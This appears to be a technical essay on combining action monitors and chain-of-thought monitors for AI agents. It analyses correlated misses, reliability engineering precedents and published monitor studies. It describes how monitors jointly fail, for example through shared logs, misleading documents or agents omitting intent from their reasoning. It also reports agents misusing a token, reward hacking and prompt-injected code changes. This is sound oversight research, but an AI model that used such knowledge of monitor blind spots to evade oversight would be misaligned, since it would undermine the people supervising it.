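The main reason to pair an action monitor with a reasoning monitor is that they read different evidence. A second action monitor with a new prompt reads the same commands and outputs as the first, so it will probably struggle with many of the same cases. In the Slack case, the agent's commands might pass for normal debugging while its chain of thought showed that it lacked permission. In another run, the chain of thought might look harmless while the commands were clearly a violation. The pair is weak when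 neither the commands nor the chain of thought reveals much, for instance if the agent treats the token as an ordinary debugging tool and its commands look like a test of the notification service. The frequency of such cases has to be measured, because it can't be calculated from the two miss rates.

A monitor with a higher miss rate can therefore be the better one to add. If a developer already has the action monitor from the easy-and-hard population, adding a second action monitor that misses 10% and has the same hard cases would give a joint miss rate of 6.8%. Adding a reasoning monitor that misses 40% of cases, whether or not they are hard for the action monitor, would give 0.10 × 0.40, or 4%. Testing the two candidates separately would wrongly favor the second action monitor. But a reasoning monitor that missed 70% would be the worse choice, with a joint miss rate of 7%. Littlewood and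 colleagues similarly argue that a very different programming method may do more harm than good if it produces much less reliable programs.

If neither kind of monitor is weaker in this sense, mixing them is safe. Suppose two action monitors have a joint miss rate of jAA and two reasoning monitors have a joint miss rate of jRR. If errors are independent on each individual case, the mixed pair's joint miss rate is at most the square root of jAA × jRR, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. When jAA and jRR are both 6.8%, the mixed pair's rate is at most 6.8%, and it is lower if the hard cases differ at all between the two kinds of monitor.

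This still does not entitle a developer to claim 0.36%. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller had found a positive correlation in one set of experimental programs and a negative correlation in another, but the negative result came from a rather contrived comparison with programs into which researchers had deliberately put errors.

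### An experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set could have filtered out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and checked their outputs against a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

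The 27 programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), which compares this experiment with a recent repeat. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

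One pair of programs shows how far multiplying failure rates can underestimate joint failures. Program 3, from Virginia, failed 2,297 times, and program 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together on about 2 of the million inputs, but they did so on 325. Program 3 failed on 0.23% of all inputs, but on about 35% of those where program 20 failed.

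About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, several programmers checking whether three points lie on a straight line forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Programs with quite different faults also failed together, which Knight and Leveson attributed to what the programs had to compute for those inputs. Two monitors could likewise miss the same harmful case for different reasons, so checking that they share no flaw would not establish that their misses are independent.

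The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual programming process, too little testing and too small a problem. They said a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. They cited a UCLA study of six programs in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

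In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults can't show whether programs fail independently, because independence concerns failures on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for independence. They also noted that their programs had an average failure rate of only 0.07%, and that every shared failure in the experiment involved programs from both universities. Their best evidence was a NASA experiment with 20 programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's. The group that analysed it, which included one of the critics, also rejected independence.

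The critics were right that students and a single small problem are a narrow basis for general conclusions, and Knight and Leveson had said themselves that the result might not extend to other programs. They also had not concluded that extra versions are useless. When they formed every possible group of three programs and let each group vote, the average failure rate fell from 0.07% to 0.004%. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were still considerably less reliable than some single programs. They also report that in every controlled experiment they knew of, several versions were more reliable than one on average.

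Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages to generate 69 programs from the original specification, and 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Having the programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to particularly hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

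Using different languages did little to make the programs fail on different inputs. Shape of Code counts 426 shared failures within Pascal, 424 within Python and 424 within Rust, so nearly all of the 429 inputs must have caused several programs to fail in every language. A difference between two programs, or two monitors, reduces shared failures only if it changes which cases are hard.

Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that engineers can't simply assume independence, and can't prove it by experiment at the extremely low failure rates that aircraft need. Developers of AI monitors have less reason to assume independence, because a joint miss rate of around 1% is large enough to measure directly.

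### Common causes and a second channel that may be faultless

Safety engineers often summarise dependence in a single number. They speak of channels, the parallel parts of a protection system that can each act alone, such as two circuits that can both shut down a reactor. In the common-cause or beta-factor model, a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable both channels at once, such as a flood or the loss of a shared power supply. The other failures are independent. If each channel fails with probability p, then

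chance that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p and β both at 10%, this is 1% + 0.81%, or about 1.8%. The total can't fall below the first term, which makes up a larger share of it as the channels improve. If p falls to 1% and β stays at 10%, both channels fail about 0.11% of the time, about 11 times the 0.01% given by multiplying their miss rates.

The model fits some shared breakdowns of AI monitors well, such as an outage in a logging service that supplies both monitors with an agent's records. It fits differences in difficulty less well. Reproducing the 6.8% joint miss rate of the easy-and-hard population would require a β of about 66%, although nothing in that population disables both monitors at once. A developer who borrowed a β of 10% from other equipment would estimate a joint miss rate of 1.8%, about a quarter of the true rate. The model also can't represent monitors that each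 tend to catch what the other misses, because for miss rates like these its estimate is never lower than the product of the two rates. Finding the right β for a pair of monitors requires counting their joint misses, and that count gives the joint miss rate for that test without the model.

There is one situation in which multiplying two probabilities is legitimate. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, took as their starting point the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main channel runs about 100,000 lines of software, too much for anyone to claim that it contains no faults. The second channel is hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer might plausibly claim that its design has no faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect", and they ask for the probability that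 it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Their result is

chance that both fail ≤ (chance that channel A fails) × (chance that channel B is imperfect)

The proof takes three steps. First, the system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect, since a perfect B would have acted. Second, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails whenever A does. Third, whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design and doesn't depend on the particular demand. A's failure on a demand suggests that the demand was hard, but it doesn't change whether B's design contains a fault. The argument from difficulty, which shows why two failure rates can't simply be multiplied, therefore doesn't apply here.

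Both probabilities are still uncertain, and doubts about them can be connected. An engineer who sees A fail in testing may wonder whether the designers misunderstood what the whole system was for, in which case B may be wrong too. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for causes common to both channels. They set C at 1 in 100,000, A's failure rate at 1 in 1,000 and the chance that B is imperfect at 1 in 100, which gives the system a failure rate of about 2 in 100,000, half of it from C. They also describe a rule for levels of confidence, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Someone who is 95% sure that A's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% sure that B's chance of imperfection is below the same bound, can be 85% sure that the system's failure rate is below 1 in 100 million.

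A simple fixed rule around an AI agent could serve as channel B. Suppose a network filter is meant to block every connection from a test environment to the outside, and the action monitor misses 10% of harmful attempts to connect. If engineers have examined the filter and put the chance of any flaw at 5%, the bound is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. Adding a C of 1% for mistakes common to both would raise it to about 1.5%. The 0.5% is an average over two possibilities. Most likely the filter works and nothing gets through, but there is a 5% chance of a flaw that could let through everything the monitor misses. The configuration error in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations was one such flaw.

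This argument doesn't work if a language-model monitor replaces the filter. One observed failure disproves a claim of perfection, and a developer who has measured a 10% miss rate has already seen many. The chance that the monitor is imperfect is then 100%, so the bound becomes 0.10 × 1, or 10%, the same upper limit that the two miss rates alone give. Further testing can't restore the claim, and after retraining the search for failures would have to start again. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, likewise restrict the product bound to special cases where the second channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect.

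Simple filters work only for a narrow range of harms. Engineers can check a filter thoroughly because "no connection to any outside address" is an exact condition that a program can test. Similarly, a permission setting could have kept the agent in the Slack case from reading the service's token. But nobody has an exact condition for a misleading summary or a subtle fault slipped into working code. For harms like these, a developer has to rely on monitors that sometimes miss, and has to find out how often they all miss the same case.

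## Causes that make two monitors miss the same case

A count of joint misses applies only to the monitors and cases that a developer tested. To choose a second monitor that fails on different cases, the developer also needs to know why misses overlap. Two monitors can miss the same case because they share a model, a log, a misleading document, a definition of harm or a team of reviewers. Giving one monitor the agent's actions and the other its reasoning addresses only some of these causes.

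### What an action monitor and a reasoning monitor can share

A developer may build both monitors from one language model with two prompts. Suppose a recent software update changed a familiar command so that it now deletes backups, and the model's training data ended before the update. The action monitor treats the command as harmless. If the agent has the same outdated information, it describes the command as routine cleanup in its chain of thought, and the reasoning monitor also misses the problem. Showing the actions to one monitor and the reasoning to the other doesn't help, because both lack the information that the command now deletes backups. A monitor built from a different model might have it.

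The monitors may also share a model with the agent. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 models, which often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn in a conversation than when a user presented the same action in a new one. In one coding test, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a planted malicious instruction. Simply telling the model that it had written the action had little effect on its ratings. A developer can therefore avoid much of the problem by starting a new conversation for each monitor, whether it reads actions or reasoning.

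Both monitors usually depend on one log of the agent's work. If the logging service drops subagent sessions, neither monitor receives the harmful actions or reasoning in those sessions. If it drops only tool outputs, the reasoning monitor may still receive the agent's description of what it found.

A misleading document that the agent reads can mislead both monitors. If the agent in the Slack case had first opened an internal guide that wrongly allowed debugging agents to use any token they found, the action monitor would have seen the guide among the tool outputs, and the reasoning monitor would have seen the agent cite it. Both might have concluded that the agent had permission. The reasoning monitor would help if the agent expressed doubts about the guide, but not if the agent believed it.

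Two monitors that share a definition of harm can miss the same case even if they are kept separate. Suppose both prompts define harm as deleting data or sending it outside the company. An agent that reads colleagues' private messages would get past both monitors, even if its chain of thought openly describes what it is doing. Testing may not reveal the problem, because a developer that labels its test cases by the same definition will label this one harmless.

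Even if the monitors see separate evidence, the same people may review both monitors' flags. Suppose each monitor independently misses 10% of harmful cases, and reviewers wrongly dismiss 5% of the harmful cases they see. If one team makes the same decision about a case whichever monitor flagged it, 1% of harmful cases draw no flag and the team dismisses 5% of the other 99%, so about 6% get through. If each monitor had its own team and the teams erred independently, each monitor and its team would miss 14.5% of harmful cases, but only 2.1% would get past both.

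Separating the monitors does remove the dependence on one kind of evidence. In tests reported in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), access to the chain of thought improved detection when an agent revealed a side task in its reasoning but left no sign of it in its tool calls.

### How often language models err together

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so using a different model for each monitor may not prevent both from missing the same case. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models on 14,042 questions and the other from 349 models on 12,032. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. The average was 60% among the 71 models,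 compared with 33% for random wrong answers, and 42% among the 349 models, compared with 13%.

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known relationship, chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

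These percentages don't measure how often both models were wrong, so they are not joint miss rates. Two monitors that both miss a harmful case always agree on it, because only one wrong verdict is possible.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that does take the frequency of shared errors into account. Their score, CAPA, starts from how often two models agree and subtracts the agreement expected if they were independent and just as accurate. It then divides by the largest possible excess, so that 0 means independence and 1 means complete agreement. For multiple-choice questions it uses the probability that each model gives to each answer, but for simple verdicts it needs only counts. In the earlier example with 200 harmful cases, each monitor missed 20 and both missed 5, so they gave the same verdict on 170 cases,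 or 85%. Independent monitors would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The score is therefore

(0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17

which is also the correlation between their misses.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. The researchers also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others, and the judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and was between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. A monitor might overlook an agent's mistakes because it would make them itself, even if the two came from different companies. But the study measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, and it could not establish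 that similarity caused the higher scores.

Studies from 2026 found the same problem in panels of newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, two judges that each err on 8% of cases would both be wrong on about 5% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

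The evidence is mixed on how much it helps to choose a model from another family, meaning a group of related models that usually come from one company:

- *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, measured an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families.
- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them on a set of hard questions.
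- Hossain and colleagues found no advantage among the strongest models. Pairs from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 among three Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a smaller open-weight one (a model anyone can download) brought it down to 0.07, although the smaller models were much less accurate.

Even a correlation of 0.34 between two monitors' misses would matter a great deal for a coverage claim. If each monitor missed 10% of cases, both would miss 4.1% of cases at that correlation, compared with 1% if their misses were independent and 5.8% at a correlation of 0.53.

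Larger panels still share some errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Kohli estimated that the difficulty of the items, measured by how much people disagreed about them, explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. But Eckhardt and Lee's definition of difficulty would also include items that are easy for people and hard for every language model, so this estimate doesn't show that difficulty in their sense was unimportant.

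Pairwise error correlations also don't determine how often three or more models fail together. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. A developer with three monitors therefore has to count the cases that all three missed.

### Tests on monitors

Judging answers to questions is not the same task as spotting sabotage, so tests on monitors themselves are better evidence. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint misses on 560 harmful agent actions. The language-model monitors saw only the text of each proposed action, which makes them action monitors. Yang also tested a filter of 174 fixed text patterns. Two of the language-model monitors, both Claude models, come close to the example of two monitors that each miss 10%:

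| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two language-model monitors | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed filter and one of those monitors | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Of the 59 harmful actions that one language-model monitor missed, the other missed 29 and the filter missed only 7, so the filter was the better one to add even though it was less accurate. Choosing monitors from different companies made little difference. Yang added rules that cut the filter's miss rate by a fifth, but those rules caught nothing that a panel of three language-model monitors had missed.

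The seven joint misses in the second row of the table are too few to establish independence, and Yang's formal tests failed to confirm it for any pairing of the filter with a language-model monitor. The filter also missed 53% of harmful actions in a set from areas its rules didn't target, such as cloud systems. Yang could not determine how much of the overlap between language-model monitors came from difficult cases. The estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses.

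Yang's results also show that the number of joint misses can depend heavily on the human reviewers. One monitor, built on GPT-5.5, sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to human review. This monitor and one of the Claude monitors jointly miss 6 actions (1.1%) if reviewers catch every case sent to them, and 31 (5.5%) if reviewers catch none.

In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026), Jha compared 24 open-weight monitors that looked for backdoors (deliberately hidden flaws) in short programs. The monitors came from nine lineages, which are groups of models descended from the same initial training. Better monitors gave more similar suspicion scores to the backdoored programs. This is partly a good sign, because two competent monitors will both give obvious backdoors high scores. Low agreement can simply mean two monitors are bad in different ways.

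Jha found that choosing the second monitor from a different model lineage did not measurably improve detection when its ability was held roughly constant. Changing a single model's prompt altered its detection score by a factor of 3.3. Jha acknowledges that the test could have missed a small benefit from mixing lineages, and that the largest monitor had only 32 billion parameters. Still, based on this result, a developer has little reason to expect that replacing one of two monitors with a model from another company will make their misses independent.

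### One source behind several monitors

Different models can also fail together because they rely on the same false information. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) propose counting the fewest faults that could make a group approve a harmful action. Suppose an action needs three approvals from five reviewers, and three of the reviewers read the same stream of system measurements. One fault in that stream could lead all three to approve a harmful action, so the count is 1. Adding reviewers can't raise the count if the action still needs only three approvals.

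The number of independent sources of evidence depends on how far back someone traces the information. Two reviewers who use different tools seem to have separate evidence, but if both tools query the same database, a fault in it can mislead both reviewers. Finding another shared origin can lower the count but never raise it.

Under the either rule, the relevant count is the smallest number of faults that could reach all the monitors. That number is 1 for an action monitor and a reasoning monitor that depend on the same log, though a fault in the log won't necessarily make both miss a case. He and Yu support their approach with proofs and simulations. The count shows where joint failures could start but doesn't measure how often they happen.

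By this count, three different models that read the same corrupted source are no safer than one. A single model that checks separate sources is better protected against false information, but it still has its own blind spots.

### An experiment with payment monitors

Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested how much sharing a model and sharing a source each contribute to joint failures. The study uses a method from distributed computing, which deals with systems of many connected machines. Engineers list the sets of components that may fail at the same time, rather than giving each component a failure rate. One set might be all the monitors that read the invoice. They can then work out which rules for combining verdicts would still give the right answer if any one of those sets failed.

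Zanolini lists the groups of monitors that might all wrongly approve the same bad action (a miss) and, separately, the groups that might all wrongly block the same good action (a false alarm). A rule for combining the monitors is safe if it never lets a bad action through, and live if it never blocks a good one. A rule can be both only if every pairing of a group from the first list with a group from the second leaves out at least one monitor.

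Suppose two such sets did include every monitor. An attacker could make the whole blocking set reject a correct payment, leaving only monitors in the approving set to approve it. But an attacker could also mislead those same monitors into approving a fraud. The rule would receive the same approvals in both cases, so it could not distinguish them.

In the experiment, an AI agent proposed payments to suppliers. Each monitor compared the payment's details with one of three sources: the invoice email, the company's own vendor record or the supplier's website. Zanolini ran four small models from different families (Llama, Ministral, Qwen and Gemma) on each source, which made twelve monitors. All twelve also read the agent's note justifying the payment. Some attacks put misleading information in a source and others put it in the note. Zanolini counted a monitor as misled by an attack if it gave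 the wrong verdict on at least half of the payments.

A pilot that used a single list for both kinds of error suggested that no rule could be both safe and live. The data showed that the two kinds of error affected different sets of monitors, so Zanolini wrote down new predictions and tested them on 6,560 new items.

The monitors misled into approving fraud formed exactly three sets, each made up of the four monitors that read the same source. How often two monitors failed together had a rank correlation of 0.70 with whether they shared a source, but only 0.01 with whether they shared a model family. The design explains part of this, because only the monitors that read the invoice could be exposed to a false one. But all twelve monitors read the agent's note, and no misleading note reliably made any of them approve a fraud.

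Wrongly blocked payments followed a different pattern. Misleading notes made sets of 8 to 10 monitors, spanning families and sources, reject correct payments. When Zanolini hid the note from the monitors, no attack made any of them reject half of the correct payments.

These patterns suggested a simple rule that approves a payment if the monitors approving it have read at least two different sources. Zanolini compared it with rules that count or weight votes, using attacks that were not used to set up the rules. The two-source rule and the best vote-counting rule both let through about 0.1% of frauds, but the two-source rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments and the vote-counting rule blocked 7.4%. A simple majority vote blocked 57% of correct payments. In the pilot, requiring approval from all twelve monitors, which is equivalent to the either rule for flags, blocked 98.5%. Many of the correct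 payments came with misleading inputs, so these figures are not everyday false-alarm rates.

The worst-case test failed. One misleading note made ten of the twelve monitors block correct payments. The other two, which both read the invoice, still approved them. But a false invoice could make those two approve a fraudulent payment, so no rule for combining the twelve verdicts could be both safe (blocking fraud) and live (approving correct payments). Zanolini had decided in advance to report this outcome as a negative result.

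Adding a thirteenth monitor, a fixed program (a rule engine) that compares the payment's details with the vendor record, solved the problem for the attacks in the study. A misleading note doesn't affect the engine, although a false vendor record can still make it give the wrong answer. With the engine added, the monitors that still approved under the damaging note had read two sources, and a safe and live rule existed again. The two-source rule then blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote count.

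Zanolini also tried three larger models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on a sample of the pilot's items. The misleading text affected their verdicts in only one case, which reduced wrongful blocking. But whenever a source contained a false account or amount, all three gave the wrong verdict on that source, so using larger models did not remove the need for separate sources.

The experiment covered one invented payment task, with sources that were independent by design. Zanolini concedes that if every source were a structured record, three rule engines would be enough without a language model. Models become useful when a check requires reading an email or judging an action that has no exact fields to compare.

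The monitors checked outside records and did not read the agent's reasoning, so applying the results to a reasoning monitor is an inference. A chain of thought is probably less independent than a vendor record, because the agent writes it after reading the same material that shaped its actions. In the Slack case, the company's record of who may use the token would be a more independent check, if the agent could not edit it.

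## What reading the reasoning adds to checking the actions

An agent's chain of thought is weaker evidence than an outside record, but it can include information missing from commands and outputs, such as why the agent opened a file. A developer that already runs an action monitor needs to know how many of that monitor's misses a reasoning monitor would catch, and most published tests don't measure this.

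### Added detection

The added detection, d, is the share of the action monitor's misses that the reasoning monitor catches. It equals 100% minus the conditional miss rate, so the joint miss rate is a × (1 − d), where a is the action monitor's miss rate.

The reasoning monitor's overall catch rate doesn't reveal d. Take an action monitor that catches 800 of 1,000 harmful cases, and a developer choosing between two reasoning monitors, P and Q:

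| | P | Q |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful cases caught overall | 900 | 740 |
| Caught among the 800 the action monitor also caught | 790 | 560 |
| Caught among the 200 the action monitor missed | 110 | 180 |
| Added detection | 55% | 90% |
| Cases that both monitors miss | 90 | 20 |

P is a much better monitor than Q on its own, but the action monitor had already flagged most of the harm P catches. The action monitor and Q together miss fewer than a quarter as many harmful cases as the action monitor and P together.

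The overall rates do limit how low added detection can be. If the action monitor catches a share A of harmful cases and the reasoning monitor catches a larger share R, then cases caught only by the reasoning monitor make up at least R − A of the total. Added detection is therefore at least (R − A) / (1 − A). For P, this minimum is 0.10 / 0.20, or 50%, so based on overall rates alone, its added detection could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Q catches fewer cases than the action monitor, so its added detection could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

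Companies usually publish a different figure, called uplift. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes it as the performance gap between monitors that can read the chain of thought and monitors that see only actions. Davies and Bearman want developers to report results for monitors that read only actions, only the chain of thought, or both, broken down by type of threat. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first standard model release to include such a comparison. Google DeepMind now reports all three kinds of monitor, and Anthropic compares results with and without the reasoning on a sabotage test called SHADE-Arena. Davies and Bearman note that the companies' results are hard to compare because they use different tasks, conditions and metrics.

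Uplift is the share of harmful cases a monitor catches only when it reads the reasoning, minus the share it catches only when it doesn't. An uplift of 10 percentage points could mean that out of 1,000 harmful cases the monitor gained 100 and lost none, or that it gained 200 and lost 100. A developer that replaces its action monitor with the new one catches 100 more cases in both scenarios, but a developer that runs both monitors under the either rule catches 100 more in the first and 200 more in the second. To let readers calculate added detection, a company would have to publish how many harmful cases both monitors caught, how many each caught alone, and how many neither caught.

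### Why an agent's reasoning might give it away

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a chain of thought to expose misconduct. The first is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which compute each new token by passing numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a high layer can't go back down to a lower one unless the model writes a token and then reads it. A calculation with more successive steps than the stack can hold therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory. Because models learn from human writing, the words in this text mostly have their ordinary meanings.

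A sufficiently hard task guarantees only that some of the model's reasoning appears in the chain of thought. A monitor can catch the harm only if the harmful behaviour itself needs that much reasoning and the part that appears includes the incriminating part. Korbak and colleagues grant that a model might write down only harmless-looking steps. They also consider it an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, though they think many harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection probably do.

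The other reason is that models often write out their thoughts even when they don't have to, a tendency called propensity. Developers typically train reasoning models by rewarding the final answer without grading the chain of thought, so the reasoning may contain things that training discourages in the answer, including an intention to misbehave. Some models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their training tasks.

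The argument from tendency also applies to easy tasks, but it offers less assurance there. Korbak and colleagues warn that when a model doesn't need to think out loud, a clean chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety. If an agent states its intention in 80% of harmful runs, finding no such statement makes harm roughly five times less likely, but one harmful run in five still has a clean chain of thought.

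How much detection a reasoning monitor adds depends on which of these arguments applies. Some sabotage is hard for an action monitor to catch because the agent planned it carefully to look like normal work. If the agent could not have made the plan without writing it down, a reasoning monitor has its best chance on the cases that the action monitor misses, which is how two monitors could achieve the negative covariance described earlier. Other harmful actions get past an action monitor because they are small and ordinary, such as a change to one setting. An agent can make that change without writing a plan, so the developer can rely only on the agent's tendency to write one anyway.

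How much a reasoning monitor adds depends on both its skill and the mix of cases the action monitor misses. Suppose the reasoning monitor catches 90% of the misses that needed written planning and 30% of the rest. If 60% of the misses needed planning, it catches 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30%, or 66%, of all misses. If only 20% needed planning, the same monitor catches 42%.

### Evidence for necessity and tendency

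Korbak and colleagues could not tell how much of the early success of reasoning monitors came from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much from models tending to do so anyway. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) helps separate the two by varying how much reasoning a behaviour needs. The researchers put a nudge in a model's input and checked whether a monitor could detect that the nudge had changed what the model did. In one setting, the monitor detected 12% of these changes when the model could act on the nudge directly. When the model first had to work through several steps, detection rose to 51%, and it rose for every model tested.

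This is good evidence that necessity helps, but the monitor missed about half of the changes in behaviour even when the model needed the reasoning to produce them. In a second setting, open-ended coding, detection was already about 84% before the extra steps, which made almost no difference. Tendency alone gave a high detection rate on one task and a very low one on another, so a developer can't assume that a rate measured on one kind of work applies to a different kind.

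*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested how often open-weight reasoning models acknowledge the influence of a misleading hint in their thinking but not in the answers they show to the user. A monitor reading only the answers would miss 55.4% of the cases where the thinking acknowledged the hint's influence. For two of the models, it would miss more than 90%. Neither text acknowledged the hint in 11.8% of cases, and the answer alone acknowledged it in only 0.5%.

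These shares imply that the thinking mentions the hint in roughly four fifths of the cases where the answer doesn't. That is close to measuring how much detection the reasoning adds, with a written answer in place of an agent's actions. But a monitor can overlook a mention. Following a bad hint is also a mild failing, and a model might be less open about something its training had taught it to avoid.

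*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) divides the failures of reasoning monitors into three levels. The chain of thought may omit the information a monitor needs, it may contain the information in a form that is hard to understand, or it may state the information clearly and the monitor may still misjudge it. A better monitor can fix the third kind of failure and perhaps some of the second, but not the first. If the chain of thought holds no useful information in 30% of the cases the action monitor misses, a reasoning monitor can catch at most 70% of those cases.

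The same study found that developers can train models to be more monitorable, with gains across several settings. A model's tendency to write things down in its reasoning therefore depends partly on its training, and the added detection measured on one model may differ on the developer's next model. The researchers don't yet know whether their gains would last through further training.

Omission is hard to measure because a chain of thought can be long and readable and still not describe how the model reached its decision. Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways this happens, and each needs its own test. A model may have already settled on an answer and write a justification for it, so researchers check whether the text mentions a factor that demonstrably changed the answer. It may need the written tokens for its computation although their ordinary meaning doesn't describe that computation,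 so researchers alter the text and see whether the model does worse. Or it may carry information in the exact choice of words, which researchers test by paraphrasing the text and again checking whether the model does worse. Davies and Bearman found no leading developer that reports a full set of such tests.

### OpenAI's tests of three views

In December 2025 OpenAI researchers published a set of tests for how much a monitor can learn from each kind of evidence, and OpenAI reused it for GPT-6 Astra. In each test one model performs a task, a second model acts as the monitor and answers a question about what the first one did, and a grader supplies the correct answer. There are three kinds of test:

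- Intervention tests change something in the model's surroundings, for instance by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests use tasks with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires particular theorems, and ask which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests ask about something measurable in the result, such as whether a coding agent cheated to earn its reward.

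OpenAI runs each test with an action monitor as well as its CoT-only and full-context monitors. It scores each monitor by g-mean², which is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. A monitor that catches 90% of positive cases and clears 90% of negative ones scores 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

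A monitor that catches 81% of positive cases and clears every negative one also scores 0.81, so such a score can't be used in the formula for joint misses. Many of the positive cases are also harmless, such as a model using a certain theorem. The tests measure how well a monitor can work out what a model did, which is necessary for catching harm but isn't the same thing.

The main result, which has held since 2025, is that monitors that read the chain of thought, with or without the actions, do substantially better than monitors that read only the actions. They also generally improve as the chain of thought gets longer. This improvement fits both arguments, because a longer chain of thought may mean that the task needs more reasoning or that the model writes out more than the task requires.

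The gap between monitoring the chain of thought and monitoring actions alone was smaller for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was harder to monitor from its chain of thought at most lengths and easier to monitor from its actions alone. The monitor that read everything also did worse on Astra at most lengths. The main cause was that Astra's chains of thought were shorter, often left out or weakened the evidence, and were more often empty or nearly empty.

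On some tests the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length. It remained on a test about destructive actions and on one about health questions that came with a patient's opinion. On these two tests, the change OpenAI introduced shifted Astra's answers, but the reason given in the chain of thought looked independent of that change. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening more widely, partly because models can do more without written reasoning.

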